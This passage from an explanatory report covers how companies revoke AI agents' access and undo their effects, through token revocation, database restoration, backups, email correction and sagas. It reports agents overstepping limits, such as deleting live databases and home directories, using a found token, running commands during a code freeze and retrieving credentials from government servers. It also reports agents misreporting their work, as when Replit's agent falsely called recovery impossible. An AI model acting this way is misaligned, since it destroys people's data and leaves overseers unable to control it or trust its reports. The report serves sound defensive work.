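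OpenAI's account of what the model had done also changed. The September email, as quoted by Information Age, said that the model had created a small test file on the server and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials. By 28 September, OpenAI was saying that the model had run commands, written files, and retrieved internal files and credentials, as reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An administrator relying on the email would have looked for one test file and had no particular reason to change any passwords.

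The test file also shows that one party may be able to find what an agent left while only another can remove it. OpenAI had logs showing that the file existed, but it had no right to delete anything from an Australian government server. Services Australia had that right but did not know about the file. The revocability test required OpenAI to be able to both find the file and delete it.

OpenAI has since extended its review of agent testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI also monitors models in training as they work, and that the company says this let it warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. At the same hearing, Anthropic testified that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government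 sites. That review could have missed breaches if the transcripts did not record everything the agents did.

### Deleting what the agent did not leave

A company that deletes anything resembling a leftover artifact, for fear of missing one, can lose files it needs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a cleanup project that led to such a loss. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, was tired of agents leaving junk in his computer's temporary folder. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and empty it afterwards.

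Claude tested whether the script would recognise the home directory, which holds a user's own files, as too dangerous to delete. The script passed, but the test's own cleanup step used the same variable name as the test. That variable still pointed to the home directory, so the cleanup deleted it. Guillemot stopped the process too late to prevent the loss. He had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data from version-control history, session logs and other sources.

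Anthropic's software had switched to an older model partway through, and Tom's Hardware suspects that this contributed. Human programmers make the same mistake. In the notation above, the home directory was in L \ A. A cleanup script can avoid this mistake by deleting only items recorded as created by the agent, instead of relying on a matching name or location.

When a cautious company is unsure, it is quicker to cancel access than to delete files. If it cancels a legitimate token, somebody loses a few minutes while an administrator issues another, but deleting the wrong folder may be permanent. Hugging Face, for example, replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution.

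### Stop first, then undo

The invented company now has its list, but it has to stop anything that can still act before it restores the 240 balances. If it restores them at six in the evening and forgets the nightly script, the script may change them again at midnight. A helper agent with a working token could do the same within seconds.

*Revoco*, an open-source tool whose developer publishes as rsh1k, builds this order into a single command. The command cancels a grant of authority and every grant derived from it, then undoes the actions taken under them, newest first. Working backwards matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a supplier, then entered an invoice for it, the database may refuse to delete the supplier while the invoice exists. The developer combines the two steps because revocation alone "stops the bleeding and leaves the damage", and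 an attacker whose actions are undone but whose grants are not revoked still has authority that works.

If the company stops the agent first by cancelling its token, any restoration that relies on that token will fail. The staff therefore need their own write access to the database, which the revocability test requires anyway. The company should also preserve evidence by suspending the helper and copying its files before deleting anything. OpenAI's responders preserved the storage of the compromised server for the same purpose.

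An approaching deadline for undoing an action may justify an exception. If the bank will cancel a payment only until five o'clock and it is now ten to five, somebody should ring the bank while a colleague deals with the token.

### The token and its copies

The token is dangerous mainly because the agent passed it on. If the agent gave the helper the same token, cancelling it stops both agents, but the database log may not show which of them made a change. If the agent instead obtained a new token for the helper, the log can show who made each change, but cancelling the original token stops the helper only if the issuing system recorded the link between the two tokens and acts on it.

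Computer scientists met this problem long before AI agents. In some operating systems, a program holds capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. A program can pass a capability to another program, which can pass it on again, and the original owner may have no idea who has it. David Redell's 1974 doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, offered a way to take such access back by using an intermediary. Applied to the accounting database, it works as follows:

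1. The company creates a small program, a forwarder, that passes requests on to the database. The company keeps the switch that turns it off.
2. It gives the agent access to the forwarder and no direct access to the database.
3. The agent gives the helper access to the forwarder, and the helper may share it further.
4. The company turns the forwarder off, and every request through it fails, whoever sends it.

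Turning off the forwarder, like the abort instruction in Yudkowsky's example, works without a list of the recipients. If each agent had its own forwarder, the company could also cut off the helper and let the accounting agent continue. But the method depends on every request going through the forwarder. If the database returns a direct link to a folder of invoices, the helper can keep using it after the forwarder is off.

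Most online services use OAuth, the standard that lets one application use an account on another. An authorisation server issues an access token, which gives access to the service, and often a longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009, 2013), by Torsten Lodderstedt, Stefanie Dronia and Marius Scurtescu, describes how to cancel these tokens. The program holding a token sends it to the server, which checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates it.

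Under RFC 7009, a server that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports cancelling access tokens. When a server cancels an access token, cancelling the refresh token too is optional. So if a company finds and cancels only the helper's access token, the helper may still be able to use the refresh token to get another.

The procedure was also meant for a cooperative program, such as an application that cancels its token when its user logs out. If the agent won't send the request, the company needs another way to cancel the token, usually the server's administration page. A reply reporting success is weak evidence that the request cancelled anything, because the server gives the same reply for a token that was already invalid. It is better to try the cancelled token on each service and check that the service refuses it.

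### A 60-minute token

Cancellation may not take effect everywhere at once. Suppose the helper's access token is valid from 09:00 to 10:00 and the company cancels it at 09:10. (An hour is a plausible lifetime: the sample grant in *Revoco*'s documentation lasts 3,600 seconds.) Three services accept the token, and each checks it differently:

| Service | How it checks the token | When it stops accepting it | Access after cancellation |
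|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting database | Asks the authorisation server at every request | 09:10 | None |
| Document store | Asks the server, then reuses the answer for five minutes | 09:15 at the latest | Up to 5 minutes |
| Reporting service | Checks the signature and expiry time offline | 10:00 | 50 minutes |

The reporting service can check offline because the token contains its own expiry time and a digital signature from the server. Both are still correct after the cancellation, so the service has no reason to refuse. For a service like this, the remaining access is the expiry time minus the cancellation time:

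10:00 − 09:10 = 50 minutes

At one request a second, the helper could make 3,000 more requests. Ding and colleagues require an agent to have current, unrevoked authority when it acts, and a purely offline check cannot enforce that.

RFC 7009 suggests addressing the problem with either extra communication between the server and the services or shorter token lifetimes. With five-minute tokens, the helper would have at most five minutes of access left, though it would have to renew its access 12 times an hour. The company must still cancel the refresh token, or the helper will keep renewing.

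The company may have cruder ways to cut off access. It could block the helper's connection to the reporting service. It could also change the key that the authorisation server uses to sign tokens, but this would work only once the service stopped trusting the old key, and it would lock out every other user whose token was signed with that key. If the company can do either of these at 09:10, it can withdraw the access then. Otherwise, the token is not revocable at the reporting service during those 50 minutes, and the company has to wait for it to expire.

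### The nightly script and the helper

Cancelling the token may have no effect on the nightly script, which could be running under a system account or using a saved password. The company has to disable the schedule and check whether a run is already in progress, since disabling the schedule does not stop a run that has started. It then has to revoke whatever credentials the script uses and look for anything that would reinstall the schedule, such as a tool that restores a server's standard settings every morning. It should keep the script for now, because the code shows what each run would have done.

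Shutting down the accounting agent doesn't stop a helper agent that runs as a separate program, and a supervising program may restart the helper whenever it stops. Requests the helper has already submitted may still finish after it stops. For example, a reporting service might take an hour to produce a file and then email it to a supplier. The company has to cancel such requests at the service carrying them out. If the helper belongs to another firm, the company can take away its access but can't switch it off.

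If the company wants to keep the helper running but make it forget the reconciliation, deleting that part of the conversation may not be enough. The server that runs the model often keeps intermediate calculations from earlier text, known as the KV cache, to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which calculations left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open after the agent abandons part of its work, so starting the helper afresh is safer.

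### What revocation leaves in place

Some effects that remain after the company withdraws an agent's access can provide new access, such as the unauthorised user account that OpenAI's responders found on 5 July. If an agent uses a token to create an account that has its own password, the account still works after the company cancels the token. The company therefore has to check everything the agent did with its access and cancel anything that grants more.

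How much an agent leaves behind depends on how quickly somebody acts. In a simulated fraud designed by *Revoco*'s developer, an agent attempted six irreversible bank transfers, and four went through before the tool's detector recognised the pattern. Setting a limit on irreversible actions in advance reduced this to two, or to one with a stricter setting. These are the developer's own figures for one scenario, but any detector that needs several transfers to recognise a pattern will be too late to stop the first.

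Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. But according to OpenAI, the agents had already downloaded four private code repositories, and changing the credentials doesn't delete those copies. In the accounting example, the 240 rows still contain the agent's figures after the last token has expired, and somebody has to restore the old ones.

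## Restoring files, code and databases

Once the company has disabled the nightly script and cancelled the tokens, it can restore the 240 balances from the values it saved beforehand. But if the agent finished on Monday and it is now Thursday, the clerks have been working in the same rows for three days.

A restoration must therefore remove the agent's effect and preserve the work that other people have done since. *Can You Undo It?* recommends measuring these two outcomes separately, because its trials showed that returning a database exactly to its starting state can erase somebody's work.

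### Four ways to restore a state

The state before the agent acted is x₀, the state it left is x₁, and the current state is x₂. In the row from the earlier example, the agent changed a supplier's balance from €4,200 (x₀) to €2,400 (x₁). A clerk has since recorded a payment of €250, which brings the balance to €2,150 (x₂).

Snapshot restoration writes the old state, x₀, over whatever is there now. It needs only a complete copy of x₀, so it works on anything the company can copy. Here it returns the balance to €4,200, which removes both the agent's change and the clerk's payment.

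An inverse operation performs the opposite of what the agent did, starting from the current state. The agent took €1,800 off the balance, so the company adds €1,800:

x₂ + (x₀ − x₁) = 2,150 + (4,200 − 2,400) = €3,950

This result correctly removes the agent's change and keeps the payment, but only because the clerk subtracted the payment from the agent's figure. If the clerk had instead entered €2,150 from a new supplier statement, the three numbers would be the same, but €2,150 would be correct and running the inverse would make the figure wrong. Running the inverse twice by mistake also adds €1,800 twice, whereas writing €4,200 twice does no further harm.

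Many actions can be undone only if someone kept a record. For example, restoring an overwritten figure requires knowing what it was. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, interviewed for IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, recommends leaving critical tasks such as database updates to an ordinary script. The script can write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact inverse operation.

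Conditional reversal is more cautious because it writes x₀ back only if the current state still equals x₁. It therefore needs a record of both the earlier state and what the agent wrote. In the example, the balance is now €2,150 rather than €2,400, so the method leaves it alone and somebody has to look at it. This can leave a lot of work unfinished.

Three-way merge suits things that divide into parts, such as a report or the source code of a program. It needs all three versions and works as follows:

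1. Compare x₁ with x₀ to find the lines that the agent changed.
2. Compare x₁ with x₂ to find the lines that other people have changed since.
3. Put back the old text where only the agent made a change, and keep the new text where only other people did.
4. Where the changes overlap, stop and ask a person.

A merge can produce broken code even when no edits overlap. For example, an agent might rename a function, and a colleague might later write new code that uses the new name. Undoing the rename with a merge restores the old name but keeps the colleague's code, which now refers to a function that doesn't exist. Someone has to run the program to discover the error.

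### The 240 rows

Staff have edited the balance in 12 of the 240 rows since Monday. For each row, the company can use conditional reversal in a single database command:

`UPDATE suppliers SET balance = 4200 WHERE id = 17 AND balance = 2400`

The command restores supplier 17's balance only if it is still the one the agent wrote. The database then reports one changed row if the balance matched and zero if it did not. Across the whole list, the commands restore 228 balances and leave 12 unchanged. The company can give those 12 to a clerk, with all three figures for each.

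The check and the change belong in one command. If a program read all the balances first and wrote the old ones back a minute later, it could overwrite an edit that a clerk saved during that minute.

Comparing values also misses some later work. A clerk may have phoned the supplier on Tuesday, confirmed that €2,400 was correct and left it unchanged. The condition still holds, so the command replaces a figure that somebody has checked. A version number that increases with every save would show that the clerk had saved the row, even if nothing in it changed. If the clerk didn't save it, the check would be detectable only if there were a note of it.

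Restoring only some of the rows can create an error that restoring all or none of them would avoid. Suppose the agent found two entries for the same supplier and moved €600 from one to the other, and a clerk has since edited the second. Conditional reversal returns the €600 to the first entry but also leaves it in the second, so the ledger counts it twice. The company needs to know which rows the agent changed together, and to either restore each group completely or refer the whole group to a person.

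The 12 remaining rows don't by themselves make the agent's work fail the revocability test. The company still has the old figures and the authority to use them, though doing so means paying someone for an afternoon's work.

### What happened in the trials

Waghmare and Sufi tried these methods on text files, on Git and on SQLite, a small database system that keeps a whole database in one file. In some of the trials, they added a later edit after the agent's change and before the attempt to undo it:

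| What happened after the agent's change | Method of undoing | Agent's effect gone? | Later work survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to another paragraph of the file | Whole-file snapshot | Yes | No |
| Edit to another paragraph of the file | Conditional reversal of the whole file | No, left for a person | Yes |
| Edit to another paragraph of the file | Three-way merge | Yes | Yes |
| Edit to the same line of the file | Whole-file snapshot | Yes | No |
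| Edit to the same line of the file | Three-way merge | No, left for a person | Yes |
| New row in a table the agent had created | Deleting the table | Yes | No |
| Change to a different row | Conditional reversal of one row | Yes | Yes |
| Change to the same row | Conditional reversal of one row | No, left for a person | Yes |

Restoring the whole-file snapshot erased later edits in all eight cases that had them. When there were no later edits, all three file methods restored the original exactly. When the attempt to save the old state failed, the set-up did not apply the agent's edit, so there was nothing to undo.

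The deleted table best shows the problem with checking a restoration by comparing the database before and after. The database matched its original state, but the new row was gone. When a different row had changed, conditional reversal did what a company would want, yet the database did not match its original state because it now contained somebody's legitimate edit. A check that looked only for a match would pass the first restoration and fail the second.

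Deleting a newly created table did not always return the database to its original state, even when nobody had touched the table. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite had also created an internal table to keep count, and this remained, empty, after the deletion. The leftover table is harmless, but it means the restoration was not exact. The ROLLBACK command could not undo changes to existing rows because it only cancels changes still in progress, and the agent's tool had made its changes final before it reported back.

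Git failed in a different way. The registry's documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is a soft reset, which moves the branch back to an earlier commit without touching the files. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent had committed during an unfinished merge, the files still matched their state before the commit, but the reset lost the markers that show a merge is in progress, so the next commit would not record that it joins two lines of work.

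The soft reset also went wrong when a contributor had added a commit after the agent's. The reset was instructed to go back one commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk. A simple guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. Git also has a command to reverse a named commit by adding a new one, but it was not among the tools in the trials.

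Waghmare and Sufi ran the trials on a small set of synthetic files and databases, with four variants of each text file and two of each Git and SQLite case. They made the edits one after another. The trials show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do.

### Drafts in a closed browser tab

An agent that operates a web browser can lose work that isn't in any company backup. If it closes a tab with somebody's half-written message, recovering the text depends mostly on how the page's developer built the editor.

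Waghmare and Sufi typed short drafts into five kinds of editor, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor. When the page saved a copy on the computer at every keystroke, the full text returned in all three, even after opening the page afresh. Another page had saved only the first edit, and Safari restored only that edit.

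They caution against blaming the browser alone, since they automated Safari differently from the other browsers. Whatever the cause, an agent should not close tabs that contain unsaved text.

### Backups that the agent can delete

All these methods need a surviving copy of x₀ or a record complete enough to reconstruct it. An agent with broad access can destroy the copy along with the original, sometimes without intending to touch either.

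A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair some software by working on copies, without changing the live files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which protected top-level junctions but not nested ones. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 48,218 were live and the rest were due for deletion anyway.

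The project used Git, so old versions of the files existed, but Git keeps them in a hidden folder inside the project. The script deleted those too, and the developer had no copy on another machine. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names without being able to recover what was in them. The developer could find out what was missing and not restore it. (The story rests on a single Reddit post, which its author has since deleted.)

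PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, seemed to have suffered the same loss in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company's cloud provider. In an unrelated file, it found a token that Crane had created for managing web addresses. The token also allowed deletions, and the volume held the live database.

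Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they appeared to be deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. His customers' staff arrived at work on Saturday with no record of who was coming to collect a car, and he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Customers who had joined since the backup were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still charging them. Even a perfectly restored snapshot can leave a company's data inconsistent with other systems that have changed since it was taken.

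Railway had separate "disaster backups" at another site, and SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* says that Railway's staff restored the database from them in about an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April. The agent therefore did not destroy every backup. According to Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" to the customer.

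Under the revocability test, PocketOS still could not undo the deletion, because the means of recovery belonged to Railway and Crane had no right to use them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he didn't know whether recovery was possible. Another customer had deleted a volume through the same interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the company's forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

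Railway's website already let customers reverse a deletion within 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, did not. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups, so customers can recover their data if somebody notices in time. The delay doesn't cover data that an agent deletes from inside the database while leaving the volume in place. A customer who had lost data that way asked for the same rescue as PocketOS, and a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two "very different scenarios".

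A backup meets the test only if the agent cannot delete it, even with a password or token it might find on the same computer. The simplest arrangement is to keep a copy in a separate account whose credentials are never stored or used on the agent's machine. The company should also practise restoring that copy to a spare database before a real restore is needed.

### The agent's word about recovery

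In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent ran unauthorised commands anyway and deleted his live database. It then told him that a rollback would not work.

In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called recovery impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but "the rollback did work". Replit's spokesman later told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the claim in a few minutes.

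Wrongly telling someone that their data is gone can do as much harm as wrongly reassuring them. They may start rebuilding on top of an empty database or let the recovery period run out. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before it answers questions about recovery. This should improve the answers, but they still aren't evidence of whether the data can be restored.

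Agents sometimes report the damage correctly. The one that deleted the 48,218 files told its user at once that it had broken something, and its account seems to have been accurate. The company still has to check the backup for itself, restore a copy and compare the copy with what it expected.

### What coding-agent checkpoints cover

Several makers of coding agents now offer checkpoints, which are saved states that a user can restore with a click. These are useful but cover less than the name suggests.

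Replit's current documentation says that a rollback returns the project's files, the development database and the agent's memory to the chosen moment. The development database is a practice copy, and a rollback never changes the production database, which holds the live data. An older Replit page, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, says that a rollback includes the development database only if the user selects it. A manager who remembers the older arrangement could easily restore more than intended.

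Code and data have to be restored together because each depends on the other. Each Replit checkpoint pairs a Git commit with a branch of the database from the same moment, according to Neon, whose database technology Replit uses. Vybe, a smaller tool for building applications, restores only the source files. If its agent has added tables or inserted data since the checkpoint, those changes stay, and the old code has to run on the changed database.

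For live data, Replit has a separate feature, point-in-time recovery, that can return the production database to any second within a set period, seven days by default. Users can shorten the period to six hours or switch the feature off, and some plans allow 28 days. The restore has the same weakness as the whole-file snapshot. It replaces everything in the live database, so undoing an agent's mistake from last night also removes a customer's order from this morning. After a restore, the user can go back further but not forward again. Restoring one of Replit's daily backups keeps the replaced data, but the user needs help from Replit's support staff to get it back.

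Replit says it also prevents its agent from modifying the production database. But the agent can change the structure of the development database, and those changes apply to production when the user publishes the application. If the agent removes a column in development, publishing can therefore delete that column's live data. Rolling back to a checkpoint afterwards would restore the column in the development database but not in production.

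Restoring an earlier version can also destroy the record of what happened. When someone restores a checkpoint in Vybe, it permanently deletes all later chat messages, which may be the only description of what the agent did after that point. On Railway, restoring a volume backup removes any newer backups, although Railway keeps the replaced volume. A company should copy the logs and newer backups somewhere else before restoring.

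Some tools rewind only the agent's own state. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *ChronoMem* that the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit applies to a single session. It does not restore data that belongs to the user or the whole application, or anything in outside systems. Their system saves a complete copy of an agent's long-term memory every time that memory changes, so a user can ask in plain words to return to an earlier version. It also doesn't try to undo the agent's effects on other services.

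Rewinding an agent's memory without undoing the effects of its actions can make matters worse, because the agent loses its record of having acted. *Can You Undo It?* cites ACRFence, a system that keeps its own list of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what a restored agent may try again. Without such a list, the accounting agent could write to the 30 suppliers a second time after being restored to Monday morning's checkpoint.

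## Emails, payments and publications that people have received

If the company restores its mail server to Monday morning, the agent's 30 emails disappear from the sent folder but stay in the suppliers' inboxes. The company is then worse off, because it has also lost its record of what the agent wrote.

Suppose each of the agent's emails told a supplier that the company had overpaid it and asked for the difference back, but the figures were wrong. A bookkeeper who reads one may check the account, complain to a manager or send the money. Even if the company could delete the email from the bookkeeper's mailbox, that would reverse none of these actions. Some effects may fall on the bookkeeper alone. An apology can't return the time if she spent her weekend looking for an error that didn't exist.

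### The output commit problem

Researchers who study how computers recover from crashes met this difficulty long before AI agents. In their systems, each program periodically saves a checkpoint and restarts from the latest one after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains that if the sender of a message goes back to a point before sending it, the receiver must go back to a point before receiving it. Otherwise the message would have been received but never sent, which is impossible in a correct run. One restart can force another in this way until every program is back at the beginning.

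That takes a lot of resources, but a company can do it if it runs all the programs, which it can't do with a supplier's. Elnozahy and colleagues use "the outside world" for whatever cannot roll back, such as a printer, which cannot take back a character, or a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has dispensed. Systems therefore face the output commit problem, which is to make sure, before sending anything to the outside world, that they can recover the state they sent it from, whatever fails later.

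Suppose the agent changes a balance at 14:07 and emails the supplier at 14:09, and the computer crashes at 14:10. If the latest checkpoint is from 14:00, the restarted system has no record of the email, even though the supplier has already received it. To prevent this, the system has to save a new checkpoint, or a log from which it can reconstruct the state at 14:09, before it sends the email. This delays the email and slows everything else somewhat.

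The rule keeps the company's records consistent with what it has told other people, but it doesn't make the email correct. It was designed for crashes, after which the company wants to keep what it did. If the company instead regrets the email, it can still restore its own balance to €4,200, but it must keep the record that the email was sent and deal with the supplier.

### An email store that could be rewound

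Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a mail server whose administrator could undo mistakes after users had seen the results. They had in mind errors such as a badly configured spam filter that loses people's mail for days before anyone finds the cause. The procedure has three steps:

1. Rewind. The administrator restores everything the server has stored, including its operating system, to a moment before the mistake.
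2. Repair. The administrator makes whatever changes are needed, such as correcting the filter.
3. Replay. The repaired server carries out again everything that users and senders have asked of it since that moment.

Recording requests instead of results lets replay recover the later work that restoring a snapshot would erase. A program between the users and the server logged each request in a form such as "delete this message", with a permanent identifier for the message. The log held the original delivery of mail that the faulty filter had discarded, so that mail could reach its recipient when the log was replayed.

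After a replay, a user's mailbox may be different. Brown and Patterson treat a difference as a problem only if the user had seen the part that changed, and otherwise consider it part of the repair. Their system kept a fingerprint of what it had shown each user and compared it with what the replay produced. If a message the user had read was now missing or altered, the system put a note in her mailbox with an apology and an explanation. They expected people to accept these notes because mail filters already replaced suspected viruses with similar ones, but they hadn't yet tested the system on people.

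The user may also have acted on what she saw. If she deleted a message because of its contents, and the replay changes those contents, she may no longer want it deleted. To be cautious, the system cancels the deletion, tells her and lets her decide again. It can do this because the deletion happened inside the mail server. If she had instead rung her bank about the message, the server would have had no record of the call and could not have cancelled it.

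People who send mail to the server are also outside it. Once the server has told a sender that a message could not be delivered, the replay does not deliver it, because the sender may already have found another way to get in touch. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final failure notice, typically for four hours, and first sent a provisional notice saying that delivery had failed and the server would keep trying. An administrator who fixed the fault within that time could still have the message delivered normally.

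In a test that simulated the peak load of 10,000 users for half an hour, rewinding took just under ten minutes. The replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived, so it took roughly another 23 minutes. This was practical for an urgent repair in 2003. Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend email on the internet, which they call the most challenging of the problems that users face. They cite earlier work on it by Rubin, Boneh and Fu, but the title of that work mentions only "unread" email.

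### Delaying, recalling, correcting and paying

The postponed failure notice is a delay, while the note in the mailbox is a form of correction. A company cleaning up after an agent can also try to recall what the agent sent, or pay for the harm. These four measures depend on different people:

| Measure | When it can work | Whose help the company needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the message or payment before it leaves | Until the hold ends | Nobody's, if the company controls the queue | Nothing outside the company |
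| Recall a message or payment | Before the recipient reads or uses it, where the service offers a recall | The mail service or bank, and sometimes the recipient | Any copies, and doubt about who saw it |
| Send a correction | As long as the company can reach the recipient | The recipient has to read and believe it | Both messages |
| Pay for the harm | After the harm, if somebody can put a price on it | The recipient has to accept the payment | The harm itself, and the time it took to settle |

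Holding an action back is the only way the company can undo it completely without anyone else's help, and somebody has to arrange the hold before the agent starts. The hold delays correct emails as long as mistaken ones, and it achieves nothing unless somebody checks the queue in time. For example, a four-hour hold on emails written at six on a Friday evening ends at ten, when the office is empty.

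Whether a payment can be recalled usually depends on the reason for recalling it. Banks can void fraudulent transactions, and United States law lets consumers dispute fraudulent charges on a credit card. But if an agent uses a valid password to pay the wrong supplier, it hasn't obviously committed fraud, and the payment will look like any other in the bank's records.

Publications are harder to correct than emails, because the publisher often doesn't know who has read them. Suppose the agent had also posted a list of suppliers with disputed accounts on the company's website. Taking the page down stops new people from reading it. To reach those who already have, the company can only publish a correction where they are likely to look and leave it there for longer than the mistake was up. (Search engines and other machines may also hold copies.)

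### What the 30 emails need

When the company notices the problem, ten of the 30 emails are still in a delay queue. Sixteen have reached suppliers who don't seem to have acted on them, and four suppliers have sent money.

A clerk can cancel the ten queued messages, starting with those due to be sent soonest. She then has to check that the queue recorded each one as cancelled, because it may have sent a message while she was working. If all ten were cancelled before they were sent, no supplier has seen them and the undo is complete.

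For the 16, the company knows only that no money has arrived. A supplier may already have scheduled a payment for Friday or passed the email to an accountant. The company could try to recall the email if the mail service allows it, but should send a correction even if the recall appears to succeed, because someone may already have read the message. The correction should give both the wrong figure and the right one, and ask the supplier not to pay. A telephone call is safer for the largest sums.

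A person or a separate program should prepare these corrections from the saved balances. The accounting agent should not write them from memory, because an agent that has misunderstood what it did is badly placed to repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then lost the user's files by moving them to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in that same folder.

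The remaining four suppliers sent €600, €1,150, €1,800 and €2,450, a total of €6,000. One of them went overdrawn as a result, and its bank charged it €35. The company therefore owes

6,000 + 35 = €6,035

The company has the money and needs nobody's permission to return it. Each supplier still went without its money for several days, and the bookkeepers lost some time. If the agent's mistake had instead caused the company to overpay a supplier, the company would have to ask for the money back.

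So ten of the emails pass the revocability test. The other 20 fail it, unless the test accepts compensation in place of an undo.

### Sagas

The company could have decided what to do about a mistaken email before the agent sent one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed something similar for databases in 1987. They wanted to run long jobs without making other users wait for the last step to finish. In their design, called a saga, each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating step that somebody has worked out in advance.

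Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to groups of AI agents. They write T for a step and C for the step that compensates for it. If step *j* fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The main example is a trip from San Francisco to Germany. The agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. Suppose the fourth step fails because the Cologne hotel is full. The system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. To use invented figures, suppose the train ticket is a nonrefundable $40, cancelling the hotel is free and cancelling the flight costs $150. The traveller ends up with no bookings and $190 less than before.

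Chang and Geng describe this outcome as a return to the original state, but in their list of compensating steps, the airline deducts "applicable fees" and the hotel applies its cancellation policy. The saga restores consistency, so the traveller isn't left with a hotel room in a city she can't reach. Other people can also see and react to each step before the saga finishes. The hotel may have turned another guest away while the agents held the Berlin room, and cancelling the booking doesn't bring that guest back.

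A compensating step can fail, for example if the hotel's cancellation deadline passes while the agents are still looking for a train, so the order of the steps matters. If the agents leave the booking that is hardest to cancel until last, they will not have to cancel it if an earlier step fails. The accounting agent could likewise have corrected and checked all 240 balances before writing to anyone.

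Language models tend to lose track of details in long tasks, so SagaLLM stores the information needed to cancel a booking separately from the model's conversation. This includes booking references, prices, cancellation deadlines and which bookings depend on others. Chang and Geng gave four language models planning problems from a benchmark. In one, a family had to reschedule a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight was delayed. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended and allowed half an hour for a one-hour drive, although the instructions ruled out both. The result supports keeping the constraints in a separate record. It is weaker evidence for the compensation, because the dinner problem was only a planning exercise and involved no refunds.

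### Repeating a payment after a restore

Compensation works only if the system still has a record of what it has done, and an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may not have one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has told to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. Then the agent crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. Since the agent now has no record of the payment, it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

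Banks and other services guard against duplicates by refusing a second request with the same reference number. That works for conventional programs, which can log the number and reuse it after a crash. But a language model writes the request again from scratch, and the wording can vary even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. In this case it makes up a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

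Zheng and colleagues tested this with one model and a simulated bank. The payment was made twice in all ten runs that included a restore and in none of the ten that didn't. Restoring the agent can therefore cause the duplicate, but ten staged runs can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The problem seems widespread. Zheng and colleagues found reports of related faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including emails sent again and customers charged repeatedly. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

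Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore a permission it has already used. If a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out, restoring the agent to the moment after the approval makes the approval appear unused. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it again. In the experiment, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

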